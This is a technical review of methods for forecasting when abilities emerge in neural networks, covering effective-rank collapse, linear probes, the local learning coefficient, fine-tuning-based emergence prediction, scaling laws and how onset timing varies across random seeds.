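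The account is better at predicting which features will become meaningful. Yang trained sparse autoencoders, which describe a language model's internal activity using many features, only a few of which are active at once. After 1,000 of 20,000 training steps, Yang ranked the features by how consistently each responded to a single part of speech, such as nouns. By the end of training, the top tenth had an average consistency of 82%, compared with 47% for the bottom tenth and 22% for chance. Rankings made before step 200 had almost no predictive value. However, these were features of the autoencoders, and the language model itself had already finished training.

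Yang also used the ratio to monitor image networks during training. When Yang removed one of the safeguards against collapse, the ratio departed from its normal course at epoch 2, and performance departed from its own at epoch 10. The ratio also departed at epoch 2 in a run with smaller batches, but that network ended up performing better than normal, so an alarm based on the ratio would have been false. Yang used one seed for each condition and chose the thresholds afterwards, so the eight-epoch lead is only preliminary evidence.

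### Slowing down in generated text

Critical slowing down can also occur in the text that a language model writes, which is a separate phenomenon from slowing down during training. In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026) varied the sampling temperature of a Pythia model with 160 million weights. Sampling temperature controls how often the model chooses unlikely words, and is unrelated to the temperature of training, which depends on the learning rate and batch size.

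At low sampling temperatures the text fell into repetition, and at high ones it became incomprehensible. Between these extremes, near a temperature of 1, words far apart in the text remained related, and the mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech took longer to settle as the text went on. This slowing is measured across positions in the text while the model's weights stay fixed, so it doesn't indicate whether the model is about to learn something.

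Nakaishi and colleagues also generated text from checkpoints saved during training. The transition between repetitive and incomprehensible text was absent at step 16 and appeared, along with the slowing down, at about step 128. This shows when the model's writing changed, but only after the fact. To use the slowing down as a warning sign, researchers would have to show that it appears before a later ability develops and does not appear when that ability never develops.

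## Do a model's representations change before its capabilities do?

A model's representations often change before its capabilities do. The best-documented early change is a fall in effective rank, but this happens in the first thousand or so steps regardless of what the network learns later, so it is almost useless for predicting when a capability will appear. Classifiers that read answers from a network's internal state are more closely tied to the task, but the published results don't show how much warning they give.

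### How effective rank works

Effective rank is a rough count of the directions that a network's representations span. To compute it for one layer, a researcher collects the lists of numbers that the layer produces for a few hundred inputs and finds their singular values, which measure how strongly the lists extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If pᵢ is each singular value's share of the total, the version called RankMe is

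RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Suppose a layer has four directions.

| Singular values | Shares of the total | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 each | 4.0 |
| 5, 5, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2.0 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.2 |

The representations in the last row still use all four directions, but one dominates so heavily that the effective rank is close to 1.

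### Collapse, recovery, then performance

Billa measured RankMe throughout the training of six transformers with 405,000 to 151 million weights. Each learned eight tasks at once: copying, reversing and sorting digits, comparing two numbers, parity, addition, finding remainders, and multiplication. Every task had three levels of difficulty, with multiplication, for example, ranging from one-digit to two-digit numbers. Checkpoints were 100 steps apart for the first 10,000 steps and further apart after that, so early changes could be dated precisely.

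The earlier version of the study, *Anatomy of Capability Emergence* (since revised and retitled), covers five models, the largest with 85 million weights. In all five, effective rank fell early and then partly recovered, and accuracy on the hard tasks (addition, remainders and multiplication) rose only later.

How far the rank fell depended on the task. Its lowest value, averaged over the five models, was 2.1 for remainders, 3.9 for addition and 5.3 for multiplication. Billa suggests that remainders need only two dimensions because a network can arrange them around a circle. The rank usually fell furthest in the layers nearest the output. In the model with 7.4 million weights, the rank for remainders fell to 10.4 in the first layer and 2.2 in the last.

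Language models go through a similar collapse at the start of training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, by Li, Agrawal and colleagues, found it in both the OLMo and Pythia families, as the first of three phases.

### Why the collapse precedes every hard task

The table shows when each network reached 50% accuracy on the hardest level of the three hard tasks.

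| Task | 405,000 weights | 1.8 million | 7.4 million | 25 million | 85 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 19,500 | 8,800 | 9,300 | 6,300 | 11,000 |
| Remainders | 16,000 | 12,000 | 9,200 | 5,700 | 6,100 |
| Multiplication | never | 56,000 | 50,000 | 46,500 | 39,000 |

Billa reports that effective rank changed first in all 14 cases in which the network learned the task. In the revision, Billa also reports that this change precedes the learning of every hard task. But there, counting as a precursor requires only that the rank reached its lowest point before the network learned the task, and a fall in the first 1,000 steps was bound to meet that criterion. The learning rate also reached its peak at step 1,000 in every run, before all 14 transitions.

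The fifteenth case, which the 100% figure leaves out, is a false alarm. The smallest network's rank collapsed for multiplication, as it did for every other task, but the network never reached 50% accuracy at the hardest level.

On easy tasks, whether rank changes before capability depends on model size. In each of the two smallest models, rank changed first on three of the five easy tasks. It changed first on none of them in the three larger models, which learned these tasks while rank was collapsing.

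The results also depend on how onset is defined. When Billa raised the accuracy threshold from 50% to 70%, the share of all tasks with a precursor rose from 38% to 62% in the 7.4-million-weight model, because a later onset leaves more time for the rank to fall and recover. An earlier onset lowers the share, which is 0% in the revision at the earliest threshold based on the log probability of the right answer. Log probability rises before accuracy, so it leaves less time for a warning. The earlier version had wrongly argued that a signal that leads accuracy must lead log probability by even more.

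### What the rank adds once the collapse is discounted

The depth of the collapse could still be useful if it showed which tasks a network would learn first. Billa tested this on pairs of tasks.

| Pair of tasks | Order predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| One easy, one hard | 65 of 70 |
| Both hard | 9 of 13 |
| Both easy | 23 of 44 |
| Order differs between model sizes | 9 of 35 |

The first result is not very useful because anyone could guess that a network will learn to copy digits before it learns to multiply them. For two hard tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 92%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. The last row shows how well the rank predicts when two tasks will swap order in a model of a different size, and these predictions were significantly worse than chance. The earlier version therefore describes its contribution as "not a prediction tool".

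The recovery in rank is no better at predicting when a task will be learned. Tasks on which the rank recovered further tended to have later onsets, with a correlation of 0.74, but the rank also has more time to recover when a task is learned later. The speed of the recovery did not predict the order in which tasks were learned.

The early reorganization may still affect what the network learns later. Billa froze one of the smallest network's two layers for the first 1,000 steps. Freezing the layer nearer the output delayed learning of the hardest addition task from step 19,500 to step 33,500, while freezing the other layer brought it forward to step 11,500. However, each freeze stopped half the network from learning, and a six-layer network showed no such difference. Even if the effect is real, it comes from interfering with the collapse, and an ordinary collapse still doesn't show when the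 network will learn to add.

### The 49,000-step gap in Pythia

The two versions differ most on language models. The earlier version found no consistent precursor for individual tasks. In the Pythia model with 160 million weights, effective rank changed after performance did. Results were mixed in the 410-million-weight model. The 2.8-billion-weight model became markedly better at arithmetic around step 65,000, but its effective rank did not change unusually at that time.

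The revision reports a gap of about 49,000 steps for logical deduction in the largest of these models. The rank had recovered by step 1,000, and accuracy reached 24% at step 50,000. This gap has the same weakness as the results from the small networks, because any ability that appeared at step 50,000 would have the same gap. If the rank for arithmetic also recovered by step 1,000, arithmetic would have a gap of about 64,000 steps, even though the rank showed no sign of the improvement in arithmetic when it happened.

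The end of the gap is also uncertain. An accuracy of 24% would not count as an onset under the 50% rule that Billa used for the small networks. The revision does not give the number of questions in the deduction task, which is separate from a 26-question logic set used elsewhere in the study. If the deduction task also had 26 questions, the standard error on 24% would be about 8 percentage points.

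### Answers the network cannot yet give

A linear probe is a classifier trained on a network's representations without changing the network. For each possible answer, it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, and it chooses the answer with the highest sum. If a probe succeeds where the network fails, the representation may contain information that the network is not yet using.

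Billa trained probes at each checkpoint to predict the next character of the right answer. Before the onset, the probes were more accurate than the network on all eight tasks and in all five models, a result Billa calls hidden learning. The table compares probes on the untrained network with probes at the last checkpoint before the onset.

| Task | Smallest model, untrained | Smallest model, before onset | 85 million weights, untrained | 85 million weights, before onset |
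|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 39% | 59% | 52% | 61% |
| Addition | 47% | 65% | 54% | 65% |
| Remainders | 63% | 69% | 66% | 66% |
| Sorting | 76% | 90% | 88% | 99% |
| Parity | 87% | 89% | 90% | 90% |

The probe results are better evidence of hidden progress than the collapse, because the probes measure information about the answer itself. Subtracting a probe's score on the untrained model removes whatever the probe can extract from random weights, and this leaves an improvement of about 20 percentage points on multiplication and addition in the smallest model.

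But the claim that the probes outperform the network compares the probes' accuracy on single characters with the network's accuracy on whole answers. If errors are independent, getting 59% of characters right means getting only 12% of four-digit products entirely right, so the network's own output could be just as accurate per character as the probes'.

A high probe score can also reflect spelling. The answer to a parity question is the word ODD or EVEN, which the network writes one letter at a time. A probe that guessed the first letter and predicted the rest from the letters already written would get 86% of characters right without any information about parity. That is close to the 87% for the untrained network.

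The table doesn't give a lead time either. At the last checkpoint before the onset, the network's accuracy may already be close to 50%, so the probe may be detecting learning that is already visible in the network's answers. On remainders, the improvement was never more than 6 points in any model, even though the smallest network took 16,000 steps to learn the hardest level. To measure the lead time, researchers would have to compare the probe with the network's accuracy on single characters, then check whether the step at which the probe passes a fixed score predicts the onset in held-out runs.

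Representations built for a particular task don't always form before the model can do the task. In Chaudhari's *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, a small transformer learns to predict where lines break in fixed-width text. Its representations come to lie along a curve ordered by the number of characters so far. This curve forms at the same time as the model begins to predict line breaks accurately, so it would have given no warning.

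### Does the local learning coefficient lead or follow?

Some researchers look for early changes in the loss instead of the representations. The local learning coefficient measures how freely a network's weights can change without raising the loss. Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and the lowest possible loss is zero. We can measure the area of weight settings with a loss below a small number ε.

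If the loss is a² + b², the settings of a and b with loss below ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε. If the loss is a², b can take any value, and the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. The local learning coefficient is the power of ε, which is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. A lower coefficient means the weights can vary more without raising the loss much, and roughly that the solution is simpler. For a real network, researchers estimate the coefficient by taking a random walk through the weights near a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises on average.

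Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the coefficient in a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient levelled off, then looked at what the model learned in each stage.

| Steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
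| 900–6,500 | Learns common phrases of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the stages "roughly coincided" with changes in structure and behaviour. They found the boundaries between stages by smoothing the coefficient's curve and locating the points where its slope was smallest. This method requires measurements from after each boundary. The boundaries also don't show what the model will learn next.

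One internal change did come before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. Between steps 900 and 6,500, the heads that would later perform induction began to read from and write to the same part of the model's internal state. But this was measured separately from the coefficient, and the researchers already knew which heads to examine.

In the earlier version of the study, Billa cites this work as evidence that the coefficient changes before behaviour does, and contrasts it with Billa's own result. In the smallest of Billa's networks, the coefficient did not change before the onset in any of 24 combinations of task and level. It changed at about the same time. Billa suggests that the coefficient may lead when a network learns a single task but not when it learns several. This explanation is doubtful because Hoogland and colleagues' language model was trained on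 varied text. The two results already agree fairly well, because in both studies the coefficient mostly changed along with behaviour.

The theory behind the coefficient can predict a transition, but on a different axis. It describes an idealized learner that weighs every possible setting of the weights by how well it explains n training examples. Such a learner favours the solution with the lowest value of approximately

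n · L + λ · ln n,

where L is the average loss on the training examples and λ is the coefficient. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but a coefficient 5 higher. The learner switches to the complex solution when 0.01n exceeds 5 ln n, at about 4,200 examples. This n is the size of the dataset, though, and a network trained by gradient descent on a fixed dataset can change solutions while n stays the same.

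The formula also implies no delay before grokking. Memorization and the general method both fit the training examples almost perfectly, so the first term is nearly equal for both. The general method has the lower coefficient, so the idealized learner should use it from the start, but real networks take thousands of steps to find it. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for shallow quadratic networks in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*. In their account, the coefficient ranks the competing solutions, while training dynamics determine when the network moves from one to the other.

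### What a small model's trajectory forecasts

The revision of Billa's study also claims that how a small model's representations change during training predicts how a large model's will change. The earlier version provides some support for this. For remainders, the lowest effective rank varied little across the five models, with a standard deviation of 8% of the mean, although the largest model had 210 times as many weights as the smallest. But for multiplication the figure was 42%, because larger models kept a higher rank. In Pythia, seven sets of test prompts had the same order of effective rank in the 160-million-weight and 410-million-weight models.

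The lowest rank for remainders stayed near 2 in every model, while the onset at the hardest level moved from step 16,000 in the smallest model to step 6,100 in the largest. A developer who had trained only the smallest model could have predicted how far the larger model's rank would fall, but not when it would acquire the capability.

The steps at which the 25-million-weight model learned each level of the three hard tasks are a better guide to when the 85-million-weight model learned them. Used as forecasts, they are off by 16% on average and by 43% at worst, for three-digit addition. The two models were close in size and had the same learning rate. Forecasts from the smallest model, which had a higher learning rate, would have been too late by a factor of 2.3 on average.

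## Can smaller or less-trained models show where an ability will appear?

Smaller or less-trained models can sometimes show where an ability will appear, but only over a short range. When every available model still scores at chance, the best-tested method has located where an ability emerges using models trained with a quarter to half of the compute needed to reach that point. Forecasts extend much further once small models can occasionally do the task. Most of these methods predict the loss or compute at which an ability will appear, and converting that into a training step or calendar date can add a large error.

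### Models that all score at chance

Suppose a developer has trained five models of increasing size, and all of them score about 25% on a test with four options per question. These scores would fit an ability that appears in the next model or one that never appears. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) use the term "emergence prediction" for forecasting from such models.

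Their method relies on fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a single task. Fine-tuned models start to beat chance at a weaker level than unmodified ones, and more examples lower that level further. A forecaster can therefore find the emergence point in fine-tuned small models and work out where it would be without the fine-tuning:

1. Take checkpoints from a small model's training and record the pretraining loss of each, meaning its loss on ordinary text.
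2. Fine-tune separate copies of each checkpoint on different amounts of task data, down to a few hundred examples.
3. For each amount, plot the score against the pretraining loss and find the loss at which the score starts to rise.
4. Fit a curve to the way this loss changes with the amount of data.
5. Follow the curve down to the handful of examples that a prompt would contain, which stands for no fine-tuning.

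For step 3, Snell and colleagues use a line with a single bend:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B.

Here L is the pretraining loss, B is the score at chance and A is the slope after the bend. The score stays at B until the loss falls below E, the emergence point. For step 4 they use

E = k · (log D)^α + C,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the data. In a made-up case with k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.70, the results would look like this:

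| Fine-tuning examples | Loss at which the score starts to rise |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.13 |
| 1,000 | 2.05 |
| 200 | 1.96 |
| 5 (prompt only) | 1.78 (forecast) |

If the best small model has a loss of 1.90, the developer can measure the first three values but not the fourth. The forecast also depends heavily on the shape of the curve. With α = 2, a curve through the first and third points misses the second by only 0.01, but it puts the emergence point at 1.87 instead of 1.78. The measurements cover a 25-fold range of data and the extrapolation covers a further 40-fold range, so a small error in the fit can grow.

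### How far ahead fine-tuning could predict

Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a public family of language models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. They fitted the curve using only checkpoints of the smallest model and used the two larger ones to find the true emergence point. The four benchmarks were MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). A forecast counted as a success if it came within 0.1 nats of the true emergence point. (A nat is the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms.)

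The method succeeded on all four benchmarks when it used all the small model's checkpoints. The researchers then removed the best checkpoints step by step to see how early a forecast could succeed. The table compares the training compute of the first checkpoint past the emergence point with that of the best checkpoint used for the forecast.

| Benchmark | Ratio of compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 |
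| GSM8K | 3.9 |
| CoLA | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 |

These ratios are somewhat generous because they use the earliest forecast that succeeded. On GSM8K, a later forecast made with better checkpoints narrowly failed, and someone who didn't yet know the answer could not have told which of the two forecasts was right. The larger models were held out, but the choice of curve was tested less strictly, because Snell and colleagues compared several versions of the method on these same four benchmarks, where they could already see which version came closest.

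A tolerance of 0.1 nats can also cover a wide range of model sizes. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 2 models on APPS, a set of hard programming problems. Without fine-tuning, the largest model, with 70 billion weights, solved only 0.16% of them. They predicted an emergence point about 0.15 nats below that model's loss, and estimated that a model would need about 325 billion weights to reach it (range 250 to 500 billion). At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats changes the predicted size by a factor of nearly three. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check the forecast against.

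The method may be more useful for comparing two ways of training. OpenLLaMA has a second version, trained on different text. Using only the small models, Snell and colleagues correctly predicted that the second version would start to improve on MMLU at a higher loss than the first. The predicted order could be correct even if both forecasts had the same bias.

Nobody knows why fine-tuning moves the emergence point. It might speed up a change that ordinary training would eventually produce, or it might bring out an ability that the model already has but doesn't use. Snell and colleagues warn that the method could work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as acting as an autonomous agent.

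### Pooling many public models

A single model family usually contains only three to five sizes, too few to show where the curve of ability against compute begins to bend. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead combines 77 public models from 21 families. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, so comparing them required a common scale to replace compute.

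They built it from scores on standard benchmarks. A model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others, so a few combined scores can summarize them all. The first combined score, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Adding a second, which emphasizes mathematics and coding, and a third, mainly for programming, raised this to about 97%.

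Ruan and colleagues then assume that, within a model family, each combined score S rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. They also assume that, across all families, the log odds of success on a harder task, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise linearly with S. Suppose there is only one combined score and the log odds are 2S − 6.

| Combined score S | Log odds | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 2% |
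| 2 | −2 | 12% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% |

A chart of success rates would show a jump between 2 and 4, although the log odds rise by the same amount at every step. Ruan and colleagues report that several tasks labelled emergent follow such S-shaped curves, and that they could predict how stronger models would do using only models weaker than the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5. They published their fitted curves in advance so that the curves could be tested against later models.

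This is easier than emergence prediction if some of the weak models already score slightly above chance. If all of them score exactly at chance, their scores can't be used to find the position or slope of an S-shaped curve. In the example, a model with S = 1 would answer about 18 of 1,000 open-ended questions correctly, which is enough to place it on the curve. A model with S = −1 would usually answer none correctly. On a multiple-choice test with four options, even the model with S = 1 would be hard to distinguish from guessing, because knowing 2% of the answers raises its expected score by only about 1.3 percentage points, roughly the standard error of a test with 1,000 questions. Pooling many models therefore helps when some of them lie on a detectable lower bend in the task's curve.

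The public models may also look more predictable than they are. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work showing that training on the test tasks, or similar ones, can cause this.

### From compute to loss, and from loss to score

Another approach splits the forecast into two steps. The developer first predicts the loss that a planned model will reach, then predicts the task score from that loss. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, so it is easier to extrapolate than a score that stays at chance. A standard formula is

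loss = floor + a/N^x + b/D^y,

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and the other constants come from smaller runs. The second step builds on Du and colleagues' results, in which models with equal loss scored alike and some abilities appeared only below a loss of about 2.2.

Suppose the first step gives

loss = 1.7 + C^(−0.15),

where C is compute as a multiple of the smallest run. An ability with a threshold of 2.2 should then appear at about 100 times the smallest run's compute. But if the true curve lies just 0.05 higher, the ability needs about 200 times. If the curve is right and the threshold is really 2.1, it needs about 450 times. The curve is so flat near the threshold that an error hardly visible on a chart of loss can double the compute. The same problem affects forecasts within a single run, where compute is proportional to the number of training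 steps.

The best-known success of extrapolation came in 2023, when OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's scores on coding problems in advance, using models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that their own method, which extrapolates across about a fourfold increase in compute, falls far short of this. OpenAI could extrapolate further because its smaller models already solved some of the problems, which gave it a trend to extend.

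A sensitive measurement can reveal such a trend earlier. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, which can measure even a tiny chance of solving a problem by sampling answers until one passes. If three models of increasing size succeed once in 10,000, 3,000 and 1,000 attempts, all will probably fail on a single attempt, but their success rate is clearly rising. PassUntil requires a task whose answers a program can check and that a model can't pass by guessing.

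Predicting a larger model's loss from smaller models is harder than smooth loss curves make it look. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted loss curves to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested the curves on models with up to 268 million. The result depended mostly on how thoroughly they had searched for good training settings, such as the learning rate. With 4 combinations of settings per model size, they could see no regular curve. With 64, the curve was clear but extrapolated poorly, and only with 256 was it accurate.

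Good settings are rarer for small models. Among the smallest, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million weights. Four random tries would find such a combination 28% of the time for the smallest models and 73% of the time for the larger ones. If a developer tries the same small number of combinations at every size, the small models will look worse than they could. The fitted curve will then be too steep, and the forecast for a large model will tend to be too optimistic.

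### How often loss fails to predict the score

The second step, predicting task scores from loss, often fails. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related loss to task performance. Only 18 of them (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as the loss fell. On the other 28, the score got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to predict, or showed no trend.

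The researchers checked whether results they already had followed one particular type of curve. They didn't make forecasts and measure the errors, so their result doesn't mean that 61% of forecasts would be badly wrong. Some of the sudden jumps might fit an S-shaped curve, but a forecaster needs to know which type of curve applies before the ability appears, when the different curves look most alike.

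The pattern also changed with details of the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA went up and down as the loss fell in one study but improved steadily in another, which formatted the task differently and used different models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study seemed to show no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

The relationship between loss and ability depends even on the text used to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a reading test called CoQA. The RedPajama models scored higher at a given loss on C4, but the C4 models scored higher at a given loss on computer code. A loss threshold therefore applies only to a particular training set and the text used to measure the loss. The 2026 study by Lourie and colleagues similarly cites evidence that models with equal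 loss have equal abilities as long as their training data are the same.

A more flexible method can reduce the average error. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the records of public models, including their past scores on a task and their losses on individual tokens. The network's forecasts of accuracy on 66 tasks were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. It also worked on model families that were not in its training data.

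But an average like this can hide a missed transition. Missing a 40-point jump on one of the 66 tasks would raise the average error by only 0.6 points. When a task is still at chance, its past scores are flat, so the forecast has to rely on the losses.

*Prescriptive Scaling* points out that post-training can greatly change what a model can do without changing its pretraining compute, so models with similar compute often perform very differently. The study therefore estimates the upper limit of performance at each level of compute instead of a typical score, which may be the more useful forecast for a developer worried about a dangerous ability. In the smallest models studied in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, some random seeds never produced an ability that others did, so a single small run is weak evidence.

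### Ranking models from early checkpoints

A developer choosing between training recipes may only need to know which will produce the best model. *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses models' early scores on other tasks to predict how they will rank at using software tools.

They looked for tasks whose scores rose and fell with tool-use scores across 34 existing models and depended more on the training data than on chance. To test for the second property, they trained some small models on different data and others on reshuffled samples of the same data, then divided the variance of the first group's scores by that of the second. The ratio was 57 for C3, a Chinese reading test, but only 0.88 for OCNLI, a test of logical inference, so differences on OCNLI could easily be noise. The forecast is a weighted average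 of scores on the chosen tasks.

The main test used six training recipes, combining three ways of filtering the data with two learning-rate schedules. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 1.8 and 7 billion weights on 3.6 trillion tokens. They fine-tuned each model on tool use and ranked the models on two benchmarks, T-Eval and CIBench. Six recipes form 15 pairs, and the table shows how many pairs the forecast put in the wrong order. Random guessing would get 7.5 wrong on average.

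| Tokens seen | 1.8 billion, T-Eval | 1.8 billion, CIBench | 7 billion, T-Eval | 7 billion, CIBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 trillion | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2.4 trillion | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.2 trillion | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.6 trillion (end) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The most accurate rankings came at the end of pretraining, when little was left to forecast. But the early rankings were better than they look in the table, which counts ties as errors. The two learning-rate schedules were identical until late in training, so at 0.5 trillion tokens the models that shared a dataset had the same scores, which produced three ties. For the larger models these ties were the only errors, so the method had ranked the three datasets correctly after 14% of training. A random guess would do this one time in six, so the evidence is promising but limited.

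Ranking the recipes by their final loss got 6 to 10 of the 15 pairs wrong, about as many as guessing would. The recipes differed mainly in their training data, so this result fits the finding that equal loss implies equal ability only when the training data are the same.

A correct ranking doesn't show when any of the models will acquire the ability. If recipe A produces a better model than recipe B, both models might learn to use tools early in training, both might learn late, or B might never learn. The final scores of the smaller models on T-Eval ranged only from 21.9 to 23.9, so the method was ranking models with nearly the same ability. Predicting when an ability will appear requires a different kind of forecast, such as Howe's prediction of an onset step for each seed. Zhang and colleagues could test whether their early scores also predict an onset, but they would have to fine-tune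 and test many checkpoints from each run.

### Turning a loss into a date

Turning a forecast such as "this ability will appear at a loss of 0.70" into a calendar date requires an assumption about how fast developers will reduce the loss. Data released in November 2026 show that such an assumption can be badly wrong. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured before any later training.

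The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These values correspond to typical probabilities of 40% and 47% for the correct token. OpenAI measured them on its own computer code, so they can't be compared with the threshold of 2.2 found by Du and colleagues.

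Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis published by the evaluation organization METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI had gone from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 by November 2026. At the earlier rate, this would have taken almost seven years, until about the beginning of 2030.

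Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. The expected date depends almost entirely on which rate continues.

| Fall in loss | At 0.022 a year | At 0.156 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 to 0.70 | 2.7 years | 5 months |
| 0.76 to 0.68 | 3.6 years | 6 months |

The faster rate is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted. If the earlier rate stays at 0.022, the fall to 0.70 would take between three and eight months.

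The fast decline may not last, either. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, part of the drop came from catching up, and a forecaster who extended the new rate would predict dates too early. The slopes also come from comparing different models, so they don't show how fast the loss falls during any one model's training.

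The loss at which an ability appears can also change. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Techkoll reports that two such indices do not show the acceleration seen in OpenAI's loss.

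So far, people have mostly matched losses to abilities in hindsight. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Even a correct match between pretraining loss and ability would go out of date. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov analysed 19 publicly available reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same pretraining loss, the capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. As training after pretraining improves, a model can therefore acquire an ability at a higher pretraining loss than earlier models needed. A forecaster who kept the old threshold would expect the ability too late, even with a perfect forecast of the loss.

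## How much does the timing vary between runs that differ only in their random seed?

The variation depends on the ability. Induction heads form at nearly the same step whatever the seed, and grokking times typically vary by 10–20%. But some abilities of small language models appear at very different steps in different runs, and in some runs they never appear. A forecaster who knows only a run's settings can't predict the onset more precisely than this variation allows, so the right forecast may be a distribution, such as a 10% chance of onset by one step and a 90% chance by a later one.

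### How chance spreads the onset

Small differences at the start of training can shift the onset of a capability by thousands of steps. Suppose a useful direction in the weights grows by 0.1% per step, as in the simplest solvable networks, and the loss falls visibly when its size reaches 0.1. Halving the starting size delays the onset by ln(2)/0.001, or about 690 steps. If the starting values follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of one millionth, the median onset is step 11,900, and most runs are within 2,000 steps of it.

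The timing varies much more between seeds if the weights grow at a rate proportional to the square of their size, as they do when three weights are multiplied together. This is because halving their starting size then doubles the wait.

The network may instead have the same small chance of finding the solution at every step. The table compares the three cases, adjusted to have the same median.

| How the ability develops | 10% of runs are earlier than | Median | 10% of runs are later than |
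|---|---|---|---|
| Growth proportional to size | 11,000 | 11,900 | 13,600 |
| Growth proportional to size squared | 4,900 | 11,900 | 63,900 |
| Constant chance per step | 1,800 | 11,900 | 39,600 |

In the first two cases, a forecaster could measure the useful direction early in the run and predict the onset for that seed. If the chance of success is the same at every step, there is nothing to measure, and a network that has trained for 20,000 steps without success has the same expected wait as a new one. Even the best single guess is then wrong by 11,900 steps on average.

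The randomness can also come from the training examples. *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* (2022) derives the probability distribution of the grokking delay in a small solvable model. In this model, the delay depends on which examples are in the training set and hardly at all on the starting weights. Some training sets never lead to grokking, and the delay grows without limit as a training set approaches one of these.

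### Scores that form two clusters

Most studies of scale train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained up to 250 models with the same settings and found that the models' scores often split into a high cluster and a low one.

| Task | Seeds per setting |
|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another, at twice the length seen in training | 250 |
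| Adding 40-digit numbers after training on up to 35 digits | 200 |
| MMLU exam questions | 80 |
| Turning statements into questions | 80 |

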